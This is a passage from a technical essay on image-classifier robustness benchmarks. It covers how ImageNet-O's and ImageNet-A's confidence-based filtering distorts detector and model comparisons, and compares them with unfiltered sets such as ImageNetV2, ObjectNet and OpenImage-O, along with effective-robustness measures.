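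- Using the highest logit instead of the highest softmax probability changed DenseNet-121 from 16.1% to 15.8% and a large ResNeXt-101 from 20.5% to 20.6%. Across more than ten models, it was slightly worse on the whole.
- Training a ResNet-50 to predict how far an image has been rotated, as an additional task, left its score at 16.2%.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" does not test two other well-known methods for detecting unfamiliar images. Outlier Exposure trains a network on additional unfamiliar images, but its inventors had been unable to make it work on full-size ImageNet-1K images. ODIN requires researchers to tune its settings on unfamiliar images, a practice that others had criticised.

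Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised a ResNet-50's AUPR from 16.20% to 21.86%, but this result is hard to interpret because the images in ImageNet-O come from the same collection. During pretraining, the network may be trained on a photograph labeled "verdigris" that later appears in the test. If the network kept its 21,000 outputs, a detector would only need to check whether the top answer was an ImageNet-1K class. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend training on ImageNet-1K alone.

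Researchers normally replace the outputs when they fine-tune on ImageNet-1K, so the leak is less direct in practice. The pretrained ResNet-50 still scored lower than DeiT-base, which was not trained on the unfamiliar images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked for a similar leak in NINCO, their test set of 5,879 unfamiliar images. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K did not help noticeably more with the unfamiliar classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K than with the others, which suggests that much of the gain from pretraining is general. However, most of NINCO's photographs come from outside ImageNet-21K, so this does not rule out an advantage from training on the exact test images.

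### A filter that acts on the score under test

ImageNet-A scores only a network's top class, whereas on ImageNet-O researchers can pair the same network with many different detectors. The filter used one of these, softmax confidence, and removed every image that it would have flagged as unfamiliar when paired with a ResNet-50. The set may therefore be unfairly hard for detectors that use softmax confidence, as well as for networks that resemble a ResNet-50.

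*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides the data to test this. It compares nine detectors on ImageNet-O and on OpenImage-O, a new set of 17,632 images that the team built from Flickr photographs. Human labellers judged that none of the images showed an ImageNet-1K class, and nobody selected the images by a model's confidence.

Several of the detectors use a network's features, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the logits. One of them, called Residual, relies on the fact that the features of training images mostly vary in a limited number of directions. It measures how far a new image's features $x$ extend outside those directions, written $\lVert x^{P^\perp} \rVert$. The Mahalanobis detector instead measures the distance from an image's features to the average features of the nearest class. ViM, the team's own method, combines the Residual score with the logits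 $l_i$, and is equivalent to the anomaly score

$$\alpha\,\lVert x^{P^\perp}\rVert - \ln \sum_i e^{l_i}$$

where the constant $\alpha$ puts the two parts on a similar scale. The score is high if the features are unusual and the logits are low.

A ResNet's features contain information that is missing from its confidence scores. The network has more features than classes, so some changes in the features leave every logit unchanged. An image can therefore have unusual features and still receive a confident answer. The ImageNet-O filter required a confident answer but did not limit how unusual the features could be.

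The next table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, so random scoring would give 50%. The familiar images here come from all 1,000 classes. The last column shows how much larger Residual's lead over MSP is on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O.

| Network | OpenImage-O: MSP, Residual | ImageNet-O: MSP, Residual | Change in Residual's lead |
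|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, a variant of ResNet-101 | 84.2%, 80.6% | 57.1%, 81.6% | +28.0 |
| ResNet-50d | 84.5%, 87.6% | 56.1%, 81.2% | +21.9 |
| RepVGG, a plainer convolutional network | 85.1%, 82.5% | 61.7%, 75.1% | +16.0 |
| DeiT-base | 84.0%, 88.1% | 63.7%, 74.5% | +6.9 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 92.5%, 92.7% | 81.9%, 88.2% | +6.2 |
| Swin-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 91.4%, 94.6% | 79.0%, 86.7% | +4.4 |

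With BiT, Residual detects the two sets about equally well, while MSP does 27 points worse on ImageNet-O. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, MSP accepts 96.85% of ImageNet-O as familiar, slightly more than the 95% that a detector assigning random scores would accept.

Residual's lead grows for all six networks, as we would expect if the filter penalised softmax confidence. It grows most for the two close relatives of the filter model, which is consistent with the filter also penalising resemblance to that model. The evidence for this second penalty is weaker, because MSP loses 27 to 28 points between the two sets with the ResNets but still loses 20 with DeiT-base. Much of the remaining difference between the ResNets and DeiT-base arises because Residual also does much worse on ImageNet-O with DeiT-base. Models such as ViT can also have fewer features than classes, which leaves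 unusual features less room to vary without affecting the logits.

Wang, Li and colleagues instead attribute the gap between the detectors to the information that a network loses when it turns features into logits. They note that feature-based detectors also do better on Texture, which was not filtered by confidence. With BiT, Residual beats MSP by 18 points on Texture but trails it by 11 on iNaturalist photographs of unfamiliar plants, so its advantage varies widely even without filtering.

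Texture is also an odd comparison for ImageNet-O, because Texture's pictures look unlike ordinary photographs. With BiT, the average value of $\lVert x^{P^\perp} \rVert$ is 8.16 on Texture, 5.16 on ImageNet-O, and 5.04 on OpenImage-O. By this measure, ImageNet-O is about as unusual as OpenImage-O, yet Residual leads MSP by 24 points on ImageNet-O and trails it on OpenImage-O. Lost information explains how a feature-based detector can succeed on images where confidence fails, and the filter explains why ImageNet-O contains so many of them.

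Further support comes from a larger benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which tested a ResNet-50 on two near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-hard. Like ImageNet-O, SSB-hard takes its images from ImageNet-21K, but its makers chose its 49,000 images by class rather than by a network's confidence.

| Detector | ResNet-50d on ImageNet-O | ResNet-50 on NINCO and SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|
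| MSP | 56.1% | 76.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.2% | 55.4% |
| ViM | 81.0% | 72.1% |

MSP moves from last place to first. The two networks differ, and Mahalanobis results depend heavily on the implementation. When Wang, Li and colleagues added features from earlier layers of BiT, the average AUROC of Mahalanobis over four test sets fell from about 87% to 56%. Even so, a ranking of detectors on ImageNet-O alone poorly predicts how they will rank on other unfamiliar objects.

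Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most feature-based detectors clearly beat MSP on NINCO when applied to a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Across a wider range of networks, though, many detectors did not consistently beat it.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set

Some ImageNet-O images also contain objects from ImageNet-1K classes, which the test set is meant to exclude. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of twelve test sets and found such objects in 20.2% of those from ImageNet-O, not counting unclear cases. The share was 4.9% for OpenImage-O, 41.6% for SSB-hard and 59.5% for Places, a set of scenes.

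Some of the contamination comes from overlapping classes. Deleting the ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-22K leaves other classes whose images also fit the deleted ones. An analytical balance is a kind of scale, and a pickle is usually a cucumber. Both "scale" and "cucumber" are among the 200 familiar classes of ImageNet-O. In other images, a known object appears in the background.

The filter probably raised the share of images that contain an ImageNet-1K object, much as ImageNet-A's filter concentrated wrong labels, because a ResNet-50 is more likely to be confident about such images. The students then had to catch them. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the students memorised "several hundred" classes, so they may have missed objects from the other classes.

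Contamination can penalise a better classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox, an unfamiliar animal, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognises the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image as familiar, and the test counts this as an error. A ResNet-50 predicts "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counts this as a correct rejection.

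Contamination also hides differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned Species, a set of wildlife photographs, by removing images that contained known objects, the share of unfamiliar images that a vision transformer wrongly accepted fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis. If ImageNet-O behaves the same way, cleaning it would reveal more of the advantage that its filter gives feature-based detectors over MSP.

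### Present use

ImageNet-O is still used, but it is no longer a standard choice. The ImageNet benchmarks in *OpenOOD v1.5* leave it out and use SSB-hard in a similar role. SSB-hard takes its unfamiliar classes from ImageNet-21K and has almost 25 times as many images. Contamination alone can hardly justify leaving out ImageNet-O, since SSB-hard has about twice as much.

ImageNet-O is hard mainly because its filter kept images that a ResNet-50 classified confidently, but some papers that use it don't take this into account. *Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-distribution Data* (2023) treats both ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O as hard because their scenes resemble ImageNet's. That is a reasonable explanation for OpenImage-O, but for ImageNet-O it leaves out the effect of the filter. The paper also tests every method on a ResNet-50d, which the filter should affect more than most networks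 because it is closely related to the ResNet-50 used for filtering.

The set still appeared in a comparison published in September 2026. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, with 21 detectors on 14 existing sets of unfamiliar images. They report the share of unfamiliar images that the best detector accepts at a threshold that also accepts 95% of familiar ones:

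| Test set | Unfamiliar images accepted | Images with known objects, according to Bitterwolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| COOD | 13.8% | 38.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Removed by hand |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 41.6% |

For EVA02-L, ImageNet-O was the fifth easiest of the 11 uncleaned sets, so it is not especially hard. The best detector on it was a newer version of the feature-based Mahalanobis method. EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21K, against the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues, so the result does not show how a model that had not seen those images would do.

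The 18.0% is also hard to interpret because a lower figure is not always better on a set that contains known objects. If a fifth of ImageNet-O contains known objects, a perfect detector would accept about 95% of those images and none of the others, or 19% of the whole set. EVA02-L may be close to perfect, or it may accept some unfamiliar objects and reject some known ones. Its result on COOD shows that the second is possible. A perfect detector would accept about 36% of that set, but EVA02-L accepted only 13.8%, so it must have rejected many images of known objects.

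Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, from labeling mistakes made by people instead of a network. Its 655 images come from the ImageNet validation set, where they were labeled with an ImageNet-1K class. A later project checked all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without any class. Annotators then kept only those for which they could agree on a specific label outside ImageNet-1K. One of these images shows a Denison barb that had been labeled "electric ray".

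EVA02-L's best detector accepted 65.0% of these images as familiar. Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance did best for six of the eight networks trained on ImageNet labels, although the lead over the next detector was only about two points for a ResNet-50. No network's confidence was used to choose the images, so these failures are better evidence of a shared weakness than low scores on ImageNet-O are. The images are also unusually hard, because people checking ImageNet's labels had already accepted each one as a familiar object.

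## What ImageNet-A says about brittleness, compared with unfiltered test sets

An image classifier is brittle if its accuracy falls sharply when photographs change in ways that hardly trouble a person. Low scores on ImageNet-A are weaker evidence of brittleness than they seem, because its builders kept only photographs that two ResNet-50s got wrong, so similar networks were bound to score badly. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are useful comparisons because their builders did not select images by whether a network could classify them. However, neither set is a random sample of photographs, and their selection rules also affect the scores.

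### ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to find out whether years of tuning models on the same test images had inflated their scores. They collected new photographs from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They showed these in grids of 48 to Mechanical Turk workers, who picked out every photograph that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who picked it is called its selection frequency.

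The grids also contained photographs from the original validation set, so the team could measure selection frequencies for both the original and new photographs. For each class, they drew ten new photographs with the same spread of frequencies as the originals. For example, if half of the original goldfish photographs had frequencies above 0.8, about five of the ten new ones would too. They then removed the labelling errors they found. The finished set has 10,000 photographs.

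Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each additional point on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had tuned their models too closely to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new set than on the old one. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that classifiers generalized poorly to them.

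Most of the drop appears to come from a flaw in how the team matched the two sets. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, point out that ten workers give only a rough estimate of a photograph's selection frequency. A photograph that 60% of all workers would pick will sometimes get eight votes out of ten by luck. The Flickr pool probably contained many such unclear photographs, whereas ImageNet's organisers had already discarded most of theirs. So a new photograph with eight votes was more likely than an old one to have received some of them by luck.

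They compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each. A few coins will land heads every time and look just like two-headed coins, but another ten flips would reveal the difference.

A simple model shows how the number of workers matters. Suppose that true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the Flickr pool, and with parameters $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ in ImageNet. If $n$ workers judge each photograph, the matched set follows the mixture

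$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 71% of the mixture comes from the ImageNet distribution and 29% from the Flickr pool. Increasing the number of workers to 40 raises the ImageNet share to 91% and so reduces the bias, though some bias remains with any finite number of workers.

Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new judgements for every ImageNetV2 photograph and a sample of the originals. The average selection frequency was 80.7% for ImageNetV2 and 85.2% for ImageNet, whereas the original measurements had put ImageNetV2 two points ahead. After correcting for the bias, they estimate that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop remain unexplained. By that estimate, less recognisable photographs account for about two-thirds of the apparent brittleness.

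Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this small corrected drop with ImageNet-A, where accuracy can fall by more than 50 points. However, the ImageNet-A figure is not corrected for selection. Like ImageNetV2's selection process, ImageNet-A's filter relied on noisy measurements, since some photographs passed only because the two ResNet-50s happened to fail on them. This noise should lower the scores of networks similar to ResNet-50 most, whereas the noise in ImageNetV2 came from human votes and lowered all models' scores by similar amounts.

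### ObjectNet, household objects in unusual positions

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet from newly commissioned photographs instead of searching for existing ones. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes, and randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. A worker might have to lay a chair on its back in a bathroom and photograph it from above. The instructions named each object but almost never showed a picture of it, because that might have steered workers towards typical examples.

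Choosing the room at random is meant to break the link between an object and its usual background, so a model that relies on this spurious cue should lose accuracy. The team also recorded the room, viewpoint and rotation requested for each image, which lets researchers compare upright chairs with overturned ones. ImageNet-A has no comparable labels, so studying its backgrounds required volunteers to draw thousands of boxes.

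ObjectNet contains 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which match ImageNet classes. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet to some of the best of 2018, and report that accuracy dropped by 40 to 45 points on the shared classes. They describe the objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, often against uncluttered backgrounds, which would make the causes of failure quite different from those in ImageNet-A. But the later analysis discussed above found that cropping to the object raised accuracy by 20% to 30%, so the surroundings affect accuracy more than this description suggests.

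ObjectNet also involved some selection based on what models recognise easily. The team rejected about half of the 95,824 submitted images, including many photographs of screens from workers who did not have the object. The screen photographs were removed because models generally recognise them very easily. This rule was much milder than ImageNet-A's, since it applied to one kind of invalid submission and did not depend on a network's prediction for each image.

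The random positions also make ObjectNet unrepresentative of ordinary homes, where chairs usually stand upright and are seldom in bathrooms. The dataset leaves out living things, dangerous objects and anything too large or too firmly fixed to move. A 40-point drop therefore shows a serious weakness with unusual arrangements of household objects, but it does not measure how often a classifier would fail in a typical kitchen.

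### Effective robustness

Comparing models by their drops in accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose one model scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a shifted test set, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is better on both sets but loses 14 points instead of 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this example to argue that researchers should separate robustness from general accuracy.

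They ask how well a model does on the shifted set compared with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on ImageNet and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted set. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to reach. A standard model here is one trained only on ImageNet-1K, without any special method for improving robustness.

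To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues plotted 78 standard models and fitted a straight line. They first converted each accuracy $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, the logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. When a test set covered only some ImageNet classes, they measured ordinary accuracy on just those classes.

For example, EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with 300 million additional images, scores 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicts that a standard model with that accuracy would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. EfficientNet-L2 lost only 7.5 points, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

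Taori and colleagues tested 204 models. A line predicting accuracy on the new test set from ImageNet accuracy accounted for nearly all the variation among standard models on ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$ after rounding) and most of it on ObjectNet ($r^2 = 0.95$). Most methods intended to improve robustness raised accuracy little or not at all above the line. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images was 0.2 points below it.

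A model with positive effective robustness is not necessarily more useful, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when researchers apply a method to an existing model. On a set of video frames, ResNet-50s trained to resist pixel-level attacks had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points, but they scored 8.5 points lower than the original ResNet-50 because the training had also made them less accurate in general.

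Effective robustness also doesn't measure weaknesses that all standard models share. If every network loses 40 points on ObjectNet, the line fitted to them is 40 points lower and their effective robustness stays near zero. Effective robustness is useful for comparing models, but only the drop in accuracy can show that they are all brittle. For the same reason, the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found greatly affects the size of the ImageNetV2 drop but probably affects effective robustness much less.

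### The bend in the ImageNet-A plot

Taori and colleagues fitted $\beta$ for ImageNet-A in two pieces that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy, because no single straight line fits the scores. They found that networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs score close to the chance level of 0.5% on ImageNet-A. For more accurate networks, each additional point on ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

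Suppose a new standard network raises accuracy on the ordinary photographs from 93% to 95%. The line predicts a gain of at least 16 points on ImageNet-A, perhaps from 10% to 26%. If the network scores 26%, its effective robustness is zero, and reporting the 16 points as a gain in robustness would only restate the 2-point gain in ordinary accuracy on a different scale. If it scored 30%, only the last 4 points would count as effective robustness.

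To see why the plot bends, it helps to start with a simple model that Recht and colleagues proposed for the straight line on ImageNetV2. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier has a skill $s$. The chance that the classifier gets the image right is $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

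$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Accuracy converted with $\Phi^{-1}$ therefore rises linearly with skill. Plotting the converted accuracies on any two test sets of this kind against each other also gives a straight line, even if one set is much harder.

A model in which ImageNet and ImageNetV2 differ only in average difficulty fits the ImageNetV2 results well. With the difference set to reproduce ResNet-152's fall from 78.3% to 67.0%, the model predicts 42.9% for AlexNet, which scored 44.0%. It predicts 72.8% for PNASNet, which fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation.

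An adversarial filter removes the easy images, so the remaining difficulties no longer follow a normal distribution. In the simplest case, a classifier gets an image right whenever its skill exceeds the image's difficulty. The filter then keeps exactly the images that are too difficult for the filter model. A new model's score is then the minimum derived earlier from the pool accuracies of the filter model, $a_F$, and the new model, $a_M$:

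$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{a_M-a_F}{1-a_F}\right)$$

The score stays at zero until the new model is more accurate than the filter model, then rises by $1/(1-a_F)$ points for every point of accuracy on the candidate pool, where $a_F$ is the filter model's accuracy on that pool. The ImageNet-A filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs. Using that figure for $a_F$ gives a slope of about 9, close to the slope Taori and colleagues report. The match is approximate because they measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs, not on the candidate pool.

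The bend therefore does not show that networks gain a new ability once they become more accurate than a ResNet-50. Under this model, filtering with AlexNet would have produced a bend at AlexNet's accuracy. Taori and colleagues also attribute most of the bend to the filtering.

However, a single scale of difficulty leaves out the differences between models' errors. In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-small had nearly identical ImageNet accuracy but scored 3.2% and 12.2% on ImageNet-A. Against the same baseline, DeiT-small would have about nine points more effective robustness. Effective robustness on ImageNet-A combines how well a model handles difficult photographs with how much its mistakes differ from a ResNet-50's, so both may contribute to that gap.

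### Whether filtering makes a harder test

Taori and colleagues conclude from the steep rise that adversarial filtering "does not necessarily lead to harder distribution shifts". They compare ImageNet-A with SWAG, a filtered language dataset on which BERT quickly overtook earlier models. Their claim is hard to assess without defining "harder".

Networks of the time scored much lower on ImageNet-A than on ImageNetV2. An EfficientNet-B7 trained with AdvProp, one of the strongest networks that used only ImageNet-1K, scored 44.73% on ImageNet-A when Li and colleagues tested it. Its estimated score on ImageNetV2 is about 75%, based on the ImageNetV2 line from Recht and colleagues and the network's effective robustness. This understates the gap, because the 200 classes in ImageNet-A are easier to tell apart than the full 1,000.

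Whether ImageNet-A is harder, in the sense of slower to improve on, depends on how we measure progress. Classifiers usually exceed 90% accuracy on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes, so they have fewer than ten points left to gain there. To reach 100% on both sets, a classifier that starts near zero on ImageNet-A must gain, on average, more than ten points on it for each point it gains on ordinary photographs.

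The gains on ImageNet-A look less dramatic when measured by the share of errors removed. Raising ordinary accuracy from 93% to 95% removes 29% of the errors, while the corresponding rise from 10% to 26% on ImageNet-A removes 18%. A model that improves from 76% to 78% on ImageNet removes about 8% of its errors there and 6% of its errors on ImageNetV2. By this measure, accuracy on ImageNet-A improves no faster relative to ImageNet than accuracy on ImageNetV2 does. On the logit scale, though, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises about three times as fast as on ImageNet in the first example, while accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises about 0.9 times as fast in the second.

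A narrower version of the claim is well supported. ImageNet-A did not stay nearly impossible after its very low launch scores, even for networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. The gap on ObjectNet remained large across six years of networks, although nobody had chosen its images to make any of them fail. A low score for models similar to the filter model is therefore a poor guide to how long a test will stay difficult.

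### Comparing gains on both kinds of set

As a check, the next table compares the ResNet-50 training changes described earlier. It combines ImageNet-A scores from Hendrycks and colleagues with ImageNet accuracy and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 from Taori and colleagues. The networks in each row were trained similarly, but the two teams may not have used the same weights.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
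|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.17% | 76.1% | −0.8 |
| AugMix | 3.8% | 77.5% | −0.5 |
| Cutout | 4.4% | 77.1% | −0.7 |
| Mixup | 6.6% | 77.5% | −0.5 |
| CutMix | 7.3% | 78.6% | −1.1 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% | 80.4% | −0.6 |

Scores on ImageNet-A rise fivefold from the first row to the last, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 barely changes and stays slightly negative. The two networks with the highest ordinary accuracy also have the two highest ImageNet-A scores. CutMix has the second-highest ImageNet-A score but the lowest effective robustness of the six. Taori and colleagues likewise found that, among ResNet-50 variants, methods for improving robustness had little effect on ImageNet-A scores.

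Despite these results, CutMix may still help with difficult photographs. ImageNetV2 contains relatively ordinary pictures, so a method that helps only with very small or partly hidden objects might not change the score on that set. But someone who claims that a method improves robustness in general should be able to show a gain on at least one unfiltered set, after allowing for higher ImageNet accuracy.

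### Models trained on web images

Models trained on web images and captions have made the largest gains. The biggest CLIP model that Taesiri and colleagues tested in their zooming experiment scored 71.28% on ImageNet-A, compared with 28.2% for DeiT-base. CLIP made fewer than half as many errors, a difference too large to be an effect of filtering alone. It is still hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better recognition and how much from making different errors than ResNet-50, the filter model, because CLIP differs from it in both architecture and training data.

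Effective robustness is also harder to interpret for such models. The function $\beta$ comes from networks trained on ImageNet, so it treats the ImageNet test photographs as similar to the training data and the photographs in other test sets as shifted. For CLIP, ImageNet itself may be a shift, and the photographs in ImageNet-A may be closer to its training data. A large positive value could therefore mean that CLIP performs well on images unlike its training data, or that fewer of the test images were unlike that data.

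Some test photographs may have been in the training data, because ImageNet-A's images came from public websites that large web collections may also cover. Barbu and colleagues tried to guard against this by putting a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet image. Researchers can use the border to find copies in a training set, and they must remove it before testing.

CLIP's score is much closer to the ceiling on ImageNet-A than the early results were. The graduate students' estimated accuracy was about 90%. If the 1.7% of photographs that Li and colleagues' volunteers rejected are all unusable, a perfect classifier could score about 98%. Newer and larger models trained on web images have probably narrowed the remaining gap. At 90% accuracy on 7,500 photographs, chance variation is only about 0.7 points either way, so mistaken labels would be a bigger obstacle to ranking the best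 models.

A model that reaches this ceiling can recognise objects that two ResNet-50s misclassified, but it may still be brittle in other ways. Filtering with those ResNet-50s could not select for errors that only newer models make. ImageNet-Hard and CounterAnimal each contain natural photographs that are especially difficult for the CLIP model used to select them.

### Whether failures exist, how widely models share them, and how often they occur

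Calling classifiers "brittle" can mean three things: that they fail on some clear natural photographs, that many of them share the same weakness, or that such failures are common. ImageNet-A strongly supports the first claim. One clear, correctly labeled photograph that a classifier gets wrong is enough to prove that such failures exist, and ImageNet-A contains thousands.

Researchers can also edit a misclassified image to investigate why the network failed. Hendrycks and colleagues changed the colours of a photograph that a network had confidently labelled "banana", and the network then classified it correctly. This result is better evidence that colour contributed to the mistake than the original error alone. It doesn't show how often colour causes mistakes, because they chose the photograph as a demonstration.

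ImageNet-A also supports the second claim, within limits. DenseNet-121 gets about 98% of the photographs wrong and DeiT-base gets 72% wrong, whereas ordinary classifiers usually misclassify fewer than 10% of ImageNet photographs from the same classes. Some of this difference comes from the change of source and the small objects, but those are also difficulties that the networks share. CLIP gets only 29% wrong, so the weakness is much less severe in at least one model with different training.

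The third claim requires a failure rate for some defined population of photographs, which an ImageNet-A score does not provide. A 2% score means a network failed on 98% of photographs chosen because similar networks had failed on them. To estimate how often it fails on the photographs before filtering, we need to know how many the filter removed.

The dragonfly counts provide a lower bound for the filter models. The filter kept 8,925 of 81,413 photographs, and each network had misclassified all ten crops of every one. If the ordinary centre crop was among the ten and the labels were correct, each network must fail on at least

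$$\frac{8{,}925}{81{,}413} \approx 11\%$$

of the dragonfly pool in a standard test. The bound also holds if the second network can choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. If another class beat "dragonfly" among the 200, "dragonfly" cannot have the highest confidence among the 1,000.

The true failure rate is probably higher, because the filter also removed some photographs that the networks would get wrong in a standard test. A correct answer on one corner crop, or more than 15% confidence in the correct class, was enough to remove a photograph, even if the answer for the centre crop was wrong. If a network misclassified the centre crop of 5% of the removed photographs, its overall failure rate would be about 15%, rising to about 20% if it misclassified 10% of them. Hendrycks and colleagues did not publish the actual rate.

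Wrong labels would lower the bound. If 1% of the downloads showed no dragonfly and all of these passed the filter, the networks would have failed on at least 10% of the correctly labelled photographs. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the bound would fall to about 6%. At 11%, every photograph that passed could be mislabelled, and the bound would be zero.

Even the original 11% covers only one class on one website, where distant or partly hidden dragonflies may be more common than in other collections. The result still supports the modest claim that failures are frequent enough to matter, since failing on one in nine photographs would be a serious problem for a wildlife survey. The ImageNet-A score would be misleading as a failure rate, because 98% is nearly nine times the 11% lower bound.

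Unfiltered test sets estimate accuracy more directly, but only for the populations their builders sampled. With 10,000 photographs, ImageNetV2 measures accuracy to within about one percentage point for Flickr photographs that passed its selection process. ObjectNet measures accuracy when objects appear in random rooms and positions. Because its builders recorded those conditions, researchers could adjust the results to reflect a more realistic mix of them.

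Suppose a network recognises 70% of upright chairs and 30% of chairs in other positions. If 95% of the chairs in real homes are upright, its expected accuracy there is 68%, compared with 50% on a test set split evenly between the two groups. This assumes that the photographs in each group resemble those in real homes. ImageNet-A scores cannot be adjusted in a similar way, because its filter removed photographs according to the networks' answers.

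### The case for testing rare scenes

Hendrycks and colleagues had good reason to collect difficult photographs without knowing how common they were. They argue that easy test images have hidden many weaknesses of classifiers. A deployed system will also encounter bad weather, partly obscured objects and unusual combinations of things, which they call the long tail of possible scenes. Each such scene is uncommon, but a system that runs for long enough will encounter many of them.

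It is hard to find such cases with an ordinary random sample. Suppose a kind of scene appears in one photograph out of 10,000. A test set the size of ImageNetV2 would contain one example on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. A network that always failed on the scene would lose only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, far less than the uncertainty in its score. Yet a system that processed a million photographs a day would receive about 100 of that scene.

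How much those failures matter depends on their consequences as well as their frequency. Mistaking a dragonfly for a banana may be harmless in a photo album, while missing a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters could be unacceptable. Average accuracy on common photographs can't replace a test set of rare scenes, which lets developers look for serious failures before the system is deployed.

Adversarial filtering is more useful for finding particular kinds of mistake than for showing that a network often fails on a class. If a ResNet-50 misclassifies at least 11% of the dragonfly photographs, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 110 failures or more, enough to show that the network has trouble with dragonflies. ImageNet-A's large pool and cap of 15 photographs per confusion help more with unusual mistakes, which a small random sample would probably miss.

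Once researchers suspect a weakness, they can measure it on unfiltered data. To test the suspected link between snow and shovels, they could compare photographs with and without snow, as described earlier, to see how strongly snow affects the answer. They could then count how often snow appears in the photographs a system receives to estimate how many mistakes the link is likely to cause.
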